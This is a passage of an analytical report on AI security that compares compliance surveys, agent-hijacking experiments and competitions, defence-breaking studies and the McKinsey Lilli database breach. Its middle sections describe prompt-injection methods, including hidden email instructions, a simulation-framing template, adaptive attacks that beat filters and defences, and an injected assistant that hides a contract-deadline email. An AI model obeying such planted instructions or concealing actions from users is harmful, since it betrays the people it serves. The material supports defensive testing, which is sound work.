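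39% of the organisations under the law had done some red teaming, compared with 16% of the others. If compliance work generally displaced testing, the organisations under the law should have a lower rate than the others. They were also ahead by 33 percentage points on assessing the impact of their AI systems and by 26 points on limiting what AI agents may do.

The law may not have caused any of this. Few of these respondents can have worked for the large model developers that must do adversarial testing under it. Companies that sell in Europe may simply be larger and have more security staff. Kiteworks found gaps of 26 to 28 points on every AI measure between organisations whose boards treated AI governance as a leading topic and those whose boards did not. One would expect this pattern if well-run companies do more of everything, including compliance and testing. A legal duty with fines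 attached may also affect behaviour differently from a voluntary framework.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey commissioned by Google, supports the same conclusion less directly. It found that AI governance was the strongest predictor of an organisation's readiness for AI, and that mature programmes went with more staff training and greater confidence. Confidence is a poor substitute for test results, since a company that has never looked for problems can also be confident. Still, neither survey supports the view that organisations with more governance do less security work.

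Breaking these samples down further soon leaves very few organisations in each group. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) cites the Kiteworks survey's finding that only 6% of education organisations had done AI red teaming. The survey's 225 respondents came from ten industries, an average of about 22 each. In a group of that size, 6% is one or two organisations.

### Breaches and their causes

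In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 34% of respondents reported that a cloud data breach at their organisation had involved an AI workload, meaning a computing job that trains or runs an AI system. Another 52% said that none had, and 14% were not sure. Sources differ on which group the 34% is a share of. The Alliance says it is organisations with AI workloads, Campus Technology says it is only the 55% that were using AI for active business needs, and Williams says it is the 89% that were using or piloting it. The share of all surveyed organisations with such a breach would be 19% by Campus Technology's account and 30% by Williams's.

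When asked for the main cause, 21% named an exploited software vulnerability, 19% a flaw in the AI model or manipulation of it, 18% an insider, 16% a misconfigured cloud setting, 15% stolen credentials or weak authentication, and 9% an attack through a supplier. Four ordinary causes (vulnerabilities, insiders, misconfiguration and credentials) made up 70% of the answers.

The Alliance's analysts argue that security teams are worrying about the wrong things. Tenable's *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) quotes their complaint that many programmes are "still treating AI as fundamentally novel" instead of applying established principles. Their evidence comes from a second question, about which kind of AI breach worried respondents most. Only 5% chose exploited vulnerabilities, the most common cause, while 9% chose insiders and 7% chose compromised credentials.

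This argument is partly convincing. Unpatched software does seem to get too little attention. But 18% of respondents named attacks on the model itself as their main worry, and such attacks were the main cause of 19% of the breaches, so on that point their fears closely matched their experience. Respondents could also name only one worry, and some may reasonably have chosen a rarer event that would do more damage.

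If respondents identified the causes correctly, red teaming the model would have exposed the weakness behind only a minority of these breaches. Penetration tests and access reviews are better at finding unpatched servers and excessive permissions. General security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 already cover patching and permissions, so the breach figures are a weak argument against compliance and a better one for including AI systems in a company's routine security work.

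The breach rate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* surveyed 459 professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI, 64% reported an AI-specific incident within a year. The incidents included employees pasting confidential information into AI tools (20%), employees using unapproved tools (19%), phishing written with AI (14%) and prompt injection (9%). Many of these would not be data breaches in the Alliance's sense.

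Kiteworks also found that organisations with more security controls were less likely to report AI incidents. Of those with two or fewer of eleven controls, 91% reported incidents, compared with 34% of those with nine or more, though only 32 organisations had that many. The controls include automatic data classification but apparently not red teaming, so the comparison supports general security work more than any of the three practices in particular.

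### Official statistics and vendors' samples

Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Tenable's article on the 51% and the 22% ends by recommending Tenable's own products for finding and securing AI. A sponsor can influence which questions are asked and which answers reach the headline, though that doesn't make the numbers false. Steve Martano of Artico Search says in Lagonsin's article that most data on AI risk reflects the supply side of the market, but IANS and Artico also sell services to the executives they surveyed.

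Vendors' reports can also contain careless errors. The later Kiteworks report gives the share of organisations with a switch for shutting down an AI system as 30% in one place and 21% in another. It also describes 80% first as the share that had any security incident and then as the share that had an AI-related one.

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides a check from a source with no product to sell. The research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of 2,112 UK businesses for the two government departments between August and December 2025. Of these businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, and 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. In that second group, only 24% had any security practices for managing the risks of AI, while 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

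Because this group includes businesses that were only considering AI, the rate among those already using it could be higher, up to about 35%. The bar for "practices" is also very low, since a rule about which chatbots staff may use would presumably count. An earlier survey, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, found that 47% of businesses using AI had no AI-specific security practices and 13% were unsure.

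Only 5% of the Alliance's respondents had none of the listed measures, compared with 69% of the UK group who had no practices in place yet. The gap is partly due to company size, since more than half of the businesses in the UK sample are micro businesses. The Alliance also surveyed people who work in IT or security, which excludes companies without such staff. Vendors' surveys therefore probably make the average company look better protected than it is, despite their gloomy headlines.

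Official figures show that about 77% of UK businesses protected the personal data they held with techniques such as anonymisation or encryption, while 14% held some that was unprotected. The Alliance's figure of 22% is much lower, mainly because its question was about AI data and also required classification. Some UK interviewees assumed that their data was encrypted but did not know, particularly when a supplier held it. Kiteworks cites a finding by the security company Thales that 47% of sensitive data in the cloud is encrypted, which is a share of data rather than of businesses.

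The UK survey has only general questions about testing and pipelines. In the previous year, 13% of businesses had carried out a penetration test of any kind. Penetration tests of AI systems need rarer skills and are presumably less common. Only 15% of businesses had reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked further along the supply chain. Large UK businesses did better, with 48% reviewing immediate suppliers. But in the 2025 Kiteworks survey of mostly large organisations, 78% could not validate data before it entered a training pipeline and 77% could not trace where their training data had come from.

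Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for basic protections in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. In the UK survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, but only 5% reported adhering to the scheme.

### The barriers respondents named

When the Alliance asked respondents for the three main barriers to new cloud security measures, 39% chose an unclear strategy, 35% a lack of budget, 31% the diversion of resources to other priorities, and 30% a lack of expertise. These answers concern cloud security in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI testing. The often-repeated figure that 31% blamed leaders who don't understand the risks comes from a question for people whose organisations lacked senior management support, so it may not describe the whole sample.

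Adrian Sanabria, an adviser at IANS, says that companies have to do a lot of custom work themselves to red team an internal generative AI system, and that this testing should become an automated check on every release, as tests of ordinary code already are. In a survey of large companies by Pentera, which sells automated security testing, 78% paid for AI security out of existing security budgets and only 1% had a dedicated budget for it.

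The Alliance's survey question on barriers had twelve possible answers, but none was the reason its analysts suspect, which is that a framework or certificate already seemed to cover the risk. A respondent who believed this could have chosen only "other", as 1% of respondents did.

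## Tests of AI agents against hijacking

The surveys count organisations that have tested their AI systems, but a weak test can make a vulnerable system look safe. Experiments on agent hijacking have measured how large this effect can be. In agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent that reads them uses its tools for the attacker. In one US government study, an agent resisted the strongest published attack 89% of the time, but an attack that testers had designed for it only 19% of the time.

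### Attacking an email assistant

Suppose the manufacturer gives its sales staff an assistant that summarises their email, searches customer files and sends replies. Anyone who knows a salesperson's email address can then send text to a model that has access to confidential discounts.

A red team would first decide which version of the assistant to attack, which tools and accounts to include in the test, and what to leave alone. It would work on a copy filled with invented customers and choose the harm it wants to demonstrate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Microsoft's AI red team works, recommends starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because the findings are then more likely to matter in practice. For the manufacturer, the damage might be a customer's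 discount reaching a competitor. The testers would plant an invented discount of 17.3% in a file and count an attack as successful only if that number appeared in a message to an outside address.

The testers then describe the attacker. Microsoft's team records who is attacking, what techniques they use, what weakness makes the attack possible and what happens as a result. In one of its examples, which also involves an email assistant, a scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The attack works because language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. The manufacturer's testers might imitate a supplier who knows a salesperson's name but has never seen the system prompt. An attacker who had read the prompt would probably succeed more often, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

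Each scenario combines an ordinary request, a place for the hidden text and a harmful goal. Ten requests, four hiding places (such as the body of an email or an attachment) and three goals make 120 scenarios. The team sets some aside to check later whether an attack works on scenarios it was not developed for.

Testers usually make the first attempts by hand, since they can see how the assistant reacts and adjust. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which typically need full access to the model. In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote instructions in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Once testers have found a promising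 attack, a program can produce hundreds of variations and keep those that come closest to the goal. Microsoft's team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, for this work after the number of products grew too large to test by hand alone.

Scoring is easy when a program can search outgoing messages for the planted discount. Judging whether a summary misled the salesperson is harder and requires a person, or a second model whose judgments a person checks. The testers record every attempt, including failed ones. They also check that the assistant still does its job, since one that refuses to open any email would be secure but useless.

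At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and leaves fixing them to the product teams, which have the resources to do so. The manufacturer's engineers could filter incoming mail, train the model to ignore hidden instructions, and require a salesperson's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The approval rule helps even when the model follows hidden instructions, provided that the salesperson reads the message before approving it.

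Engineers keep the successful attacks and run them again before each release. This regression test shows whether an old fault has come back, but it can't find new faults, so after every fix the testers also need to attack again, knowing what the fix is. The manufacturer's competitor learned this when its testers' new PDFs got past its filter.

### From 11% to 81%

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the government study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025. CAISI is part of NIST and was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested agents running on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was among the most resistant to hijacking at the time.

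The tests used AgentDojo, a free test environment from the university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data that contains an attack. If it completes the attacker's task, it has been hijacked. The documentation for one version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, shows how to run the test on a chosen model with a few typed commands.

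The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so they could not tune the attacks' wording to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

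The model was the same in both measurements. The updated Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did, and a company that tested it only with those attacks would have measured that improvement correctly and satisfied Measure 2.7 of the NIST framework.

CAISI also gave the attacker more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted website, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across a set of five goals, but this average combined very different risks. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to run a malicious script, which succeeded often and could give the attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom succeeded less often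 but would do great damage. The manufacturer would therefore need a separate figure for leaked discounts, because an average over all harms could hide how often they occur.

The study covers a single model that is now two years old, so its percentages don't describe current products.

### What an attack success rate means

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

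If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose the sales assistant resists 98% of malicious emails, so *p* is 2%. The chance that 50 emails all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A supplier who sent one such email a week would probably succeed within a year.

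Real attempts are rarely independent. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success, but CAISI measured a success rate of 80% after 25 attempts. This is probably because some combinations of task and attack nearly always work and others almost never do. In the extreme case, an attack that always works on half the tasks and never on the other half has a 50% success rate whether it is tried once or a hundred times.

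Repeated attempts also raised the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. It overestimates the risk from repeating a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than it predicts.

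A test in which no attack succeeds needs similar care. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attacks would all fail would be about 5%. After 300 failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. If all 300 emails hid their instructions in invisible text, it doesn't apply to emails with visible instructions. Even a 1% rate may be too high. If 40 salespeople each receive one malicious email a month, the manufacturer should expect about five successful attacks a year at that rate.

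The success rate also depends on what the testers count as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648 as successful, so a company could truthfully publish a success rate of either 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

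### Two public competitions

A public competition can find people with more imagination and time than a company's own testers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

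The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks through material that the agent read, such as a log entry or web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the goal was to make the agent do something forbidden, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2% respectively. The manufacturer would learn little about its email assistant from attacks typed into the chat, because incoming emails pose the greater risk.

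Gray Swan's researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of settings with one attempt per setting, and most approached 100% with ten. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model, so they resemble what an attacker with a good library of attacks could achieve, not a beginner. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so organizations that buy a better model still need to test it.

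The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed followed in late 2025, with 464 participants and 13 models. The task was harder because in most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant for urgent messages. Hidden text in a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

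Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 60 times in some 12,000 attempts, across 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes against all the models accumulated at a roughly constant pace, with little sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Because the models differed so widely, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such results can help buyers choose between them.

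Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a strong model and use it on a company that nobody has yet targeted.

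Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn. But the participants couldn't continue the conversation after the agent replied, whereas a real attacker could send another email.

### Breaking twelve defences

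Developers have proposed many defences against these attacks and often report attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks, which are redesigned against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

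The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed candidate texts, tried them, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. In another, the attacking model learned from its scores through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

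Two of the defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% with the adaptive search. One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not prevent this, because the agent treated the harmful action as part of carrying out that request.

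Training models to resist injections did not help much more. MetaSecAlign was trained this way, and its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Filters that inspect text for signs of an attack also did badly. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

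MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions must have come from the data. The search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and could write text that had a different effect in each run.

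Fixed test sets make a defence look stronger than it is because its developers often know the attacks in advance and may train on them. The attacks also predate the defence, so nobody wrote them to get around it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop models from training on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That addresses memorisation, but old attacks kept private still weren't designed to defeat the newer defence.

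Nasr and colleagues' percentages show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not how likely a single malicious email is to succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their program could see the filter's confidence score. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what the manufacturer receives. Vendors that advertise a near-zero success rate for attacks should disclose who carried out the tests.

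People were still better attackers than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the humans because there were hundreds of them, but it suggests that a company relying only on an automated scanner would miss some attacks. The researchers also found that models used as judges can be unreliable, and checked all their attacks by hand.

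### Results from 2026

The best models have since become much harder to hijack with known attacks. Claude Opus 5, from the summer of 2026, was hijacked in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models' results come from a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. It replaced the benchmark from the spring 2025 competition because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3%.

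Adaptive attackers still succeed more often than fixed lists of attacks. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an automated attacker also from Gray Swan, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. The 7.03% rate is about fourteen times the rate from the fixed benchmark, though the scenarios also differed.

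Attack success also depends on the type of work. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a coding test, even over 200 attempts. But when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The newer Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 in coding, possibly only because the attacker improved between the two tests.

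OpenAI has automated much of its red teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had outgrown the commonly used robustness tests and that existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 Sol directly through the chat, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In tests with instructions hidden in outside content, the average success rate was 3.77%. As in the 2025 competition, attacks through outside content succeeded more often than attacks through the chat, but both rates were much lower.

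OpenAI reported that, of its GPT-6 models of October 2026, Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* by the Chinese journalist 鲍. Luna's failure rate was therefore 4.20%, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so either the smaller model became slightly worse or the test became harder. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, which may learn to resist GPT-Red without becoming equally good at resisting other attackers.

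Independent researchers have found higher rates with new kinds of attack, although they mostly tested older or smaller models. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) examines attacks that tamper with the task the agent is already doing instead of telling it to do something else. Without defences, these succeeded between 11.1% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the model. Spotlighting hardly helped, reducing the rate for the weakest model from 23.2% to 22.1%. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Three Claude models of the same generation show how much the choice of test matters:

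| Model | Success rate in the competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 11.1% | *Beyond Instruction Override* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 8.4% | *INFUSE* |

Part of the difference comes from the rules. The competition's rate includes every clumsy first attempt, and an attack usually had to stay hidden to count as a success. The second figures come from attacks that researchers had selected or designed. *INFUSE* also reports a harm that attack success rates don't measure. Under attack, Haiku 4.5's score on ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. A drop like this is an availability problem even if the agent never leaks information.

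Progress since 2025 is therefore hard to sum up in one number. The success rate of a single attempt using a known attack has fallen to a few tenths of a percent on the best models. Rates of several percent are still common when attackers adapt or use unfamiliar kinds of attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved. This strengthens Dziemian and colleagues' argument for defences outside the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from its decisions about actions.

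Tests also go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of Gray Swan's hijacking competition between January and August 2026. A company that tested its assistant once, in early 2025, would know very little about how well it resists current attacks.

### Whether red teaming is for show

Red teaming is so loosely defined that some people doubt it deserves its reputation. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They propose a set of questions for planning and reporting an exercise.

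*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current AI red teaming concentrates on technical flaws in models and neglects what cybersecurity has learned over decades about testing whole systems.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft agree with much of this. They acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and insist that it should imitate real attacks on complete products, including databases, filters and other ordinary software. They also distinguish it from benchmarking, which can measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. For example, no existing list of prompts would have tested whether a language model could run telephone scams, so the team connected one to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer.

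This is a good answer to the charge that red teaming has to be narrow, but a weaker answer to the charge that red teaming is for show, because the evidence is a few case studies that Microsoft chose. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but those totals don't show how many serious faults it found, how many the product teams fixed, or whether the fixes survived another attack. CAISI's study is more persuasive on this point because it includes measurements from before and after the new attacks. Microsoft's team doesn't promise that its work will make a product safe, and the last of its eight lessons is that securing AI systems "will never be complete".

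## McKinsey's Lilli platform and the protection of stored AI data

An attacker who reaches the database behind an AI system doesn't have to get a model to follow planted text, as the testers in the hijacking experiments did. In February 2026, an automated agent got into the database of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The database held tens of millions of chat messages and the instructions for how Lilli's models should behave.

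### What CodeWall reported

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and its consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. Jacky Wright, then the firm's technology chief, described the design to The Stack in early 2025. Lilli converts document passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning and let software find passages on similar subjects. When a consultant asks a question, Lilli retrieves the closest passages, ranks and filters them, and has a language model write an answer with citations. The manufacturer's chatbot works in much the same way with leave rules and contracts.

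CodeWall, a London start-up, sells security testing in which AI agents attack systems. According to its own account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, its agent started on 28 February 2026 with McKinsey's domain name and no password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them did not require a login.

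One of the 22 had a SQL injection flaw. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database, and an injection flaw lets an outsider's text become part of a command. Programmers have known about the problem since the 1990s and normally prevent it by sending a user's text to the database separately from the command. Lilli's programmers had done this for the values in a request but not for the names of the data fields. Common scanners tend to miss this variant of the flaw. The agent also found that Lilli would return an employee's search history without checking who had requested it.

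CodeWall said the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack had used $20 worth of model output. CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages in plaintext, records of 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's documents, and 95 configurations containing system prompts and model settings. Some later accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), describe the configurations as 95 system prompts, which slightly overstates CodeWall's claim.

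CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

### Reachable, read and copied

McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the issue within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not give its own figures for the messages, accounts or prompts that had been accessible.

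The two accounts are compatible if the agent could reach far more than it read. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible, but his main criticism is that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its totals could be counts of database rows.

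The figure of 46.5 million is almost certainly the number of messages an attacker could have copied, rather than the number CodeWall's agent read. To read them all in two hours, the agent would have had to read about 6,500 a second through a flaw that at first revealed data only piecemeal in error messages, whereas counting the rows in a table takes a single command. CodeWall also said it had limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

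The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes the 728,000 files that the agent found as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall says the records also included download addresses, but it has not shown that those addresses worked for an outsider. File names can still be damaging, since one that contains two companies' names and the word "merger" can reveal a possible deal.

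McKinsey's finding has limits as well. Investigators can find only the traces that a system recorded, and Lilli had been running for more than two years. The firm didn't say how long the flaw had existed or how far back its logs went. Its statement also covers client data specifically, whereas CodeWall reported seeing employees' identifiers.

No one has reported that the agent changed a prompt. CodeWall describes what an attacker could have done with write access, but McKinsey has not publicly confirmed that the agent had it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claim of read and write access to CodeWall and records as confirmed only that a vulnerability existed and that McKinsey fixed it.

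CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee, and the published account ends with an invitation to prospective customers. About a month later, CodeWall gained access to nearly 10,000 AI conversations at a rival consultancy, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. By October, it had raised $4 million, as SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reports. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but CodeWall's commercial interest is a reason to treat the largest numbers with caution.

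Sources also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities through a public programme, and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) treats the attack as part of it. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed whether the programme covered Lilli's production database. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered the policy to be authorisation, but he also asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action. An organisation that publishes such a policy can avoid this dispute by stating which systems outsiders may attack and when they must stop reading data.

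### An ordinary flaw with AI consequences

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that Lilli suffered a familiar software failure rather than a jailbreak, since nobody had to trick a model into breaking its rules. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, so he would have had more to gain from calling it an AI failure. Kiledjian independently reached the same conclusion.

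A red team that attacked Lilli only by chatting with it would probably never have found the flaw. The right test was a thorough penetration test of the endpoints, including unusual parts of each request. Sinha and colleagues' review suggested this gap, because the AI red teams in the published papers left ordinary vulnerabilities to others.

The AI-specific risk came from the contents of Lilli's database. Employees tell a chatbot things that they would once have said in a meeting or kept to themselves, and Lilli stored those conversations in one place. The 3.68 million document passages were a second copy of the firm's research, outside the systems that held the originals. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have used a flaw in a search function to change the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received.

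Suppose the manufacturer had built its chatbot this way. An intruder could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to give a certain account number whenever anyone asks for a supplier's bank details. This would not require a software release, so none of the usual release checks would run. Employees would see the same chatbot as before, and an accountant would pay the fraudster.

CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no log trail. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because many databases can record every change and some companies keep earlier versions of their prompts. An intruder's change might well appear in those records, but somebody would have to be watching for it to notice.

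### Policies, certificates and tests at McKinsey

McKinsey had documented many security measures. Its *Information Security Program Overview* (2025), last reviewed a year before the attack, describes a matrix of data classifications, encrypted devices, regular vulnerability scans and penetration tests by outside firms. Under its access rules, systems should deny access unless it has been explicitly granted, and users should need more than a password to open applications with confidential data. McKinsey's disclosure report for 2025 also lists a SOC 2 attestation, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering its global staff and IT systems, and the UK's Cyber Essentials certificates.

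The 22 Lilli endpoints that required no login plainly broke the rule on denying access, but the auditors may still have done their work correctly. SOC 2 auditors often test a sample of controls, and it isn't public whether their sample included Lilli's endpoints. A certificate for the whole firm confirms that it has a system for managing security, but one of its many applications can still contain a mistake.

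McKinsey tested its systems as well as relying on certificates. Price says that this testing is rigorous and that neither McKinsey's own tools nor outside penetration testers had found the flaw in more than two years. He is an outsider, and his product looks better if others missed the flaw, but his description matches the written programme. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, against Lilli, and it found nothing. The weakness seems to have been in the tests themselves, because a scanner, like the fixed attack lists used on AI agents, looks for the mistakes its makers anticipated.

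Even if every scanner missed the injection flaw, testers could have caught the problem simply by sending each of the roughly 200 endpoints a request without logging in, then investigating why 22 of them responded. Some applications have good reasons for a public endpoint, such as a login page, but there would have been no good reason to let unauthenticated users write to the production database.

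### Classifying AI data

The joint guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners covers the steps before and after a failure like this. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which announced the guidance on 22 May 2025, recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The non-binding guidance puts classification before encryption.

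The manufacturer would begin with an inventory of the original documents, the passages and embeddings its software made from them, the help-desk exchanges used for training, the trained weights, the system prompt, employees' messages, the logs and all backups. It would also have to ask its suppliers what they keep. CodeWall reported finding traces of 1.1 million files that had passed through outside AI services, and an inventory of the company's own servers would have missed them.

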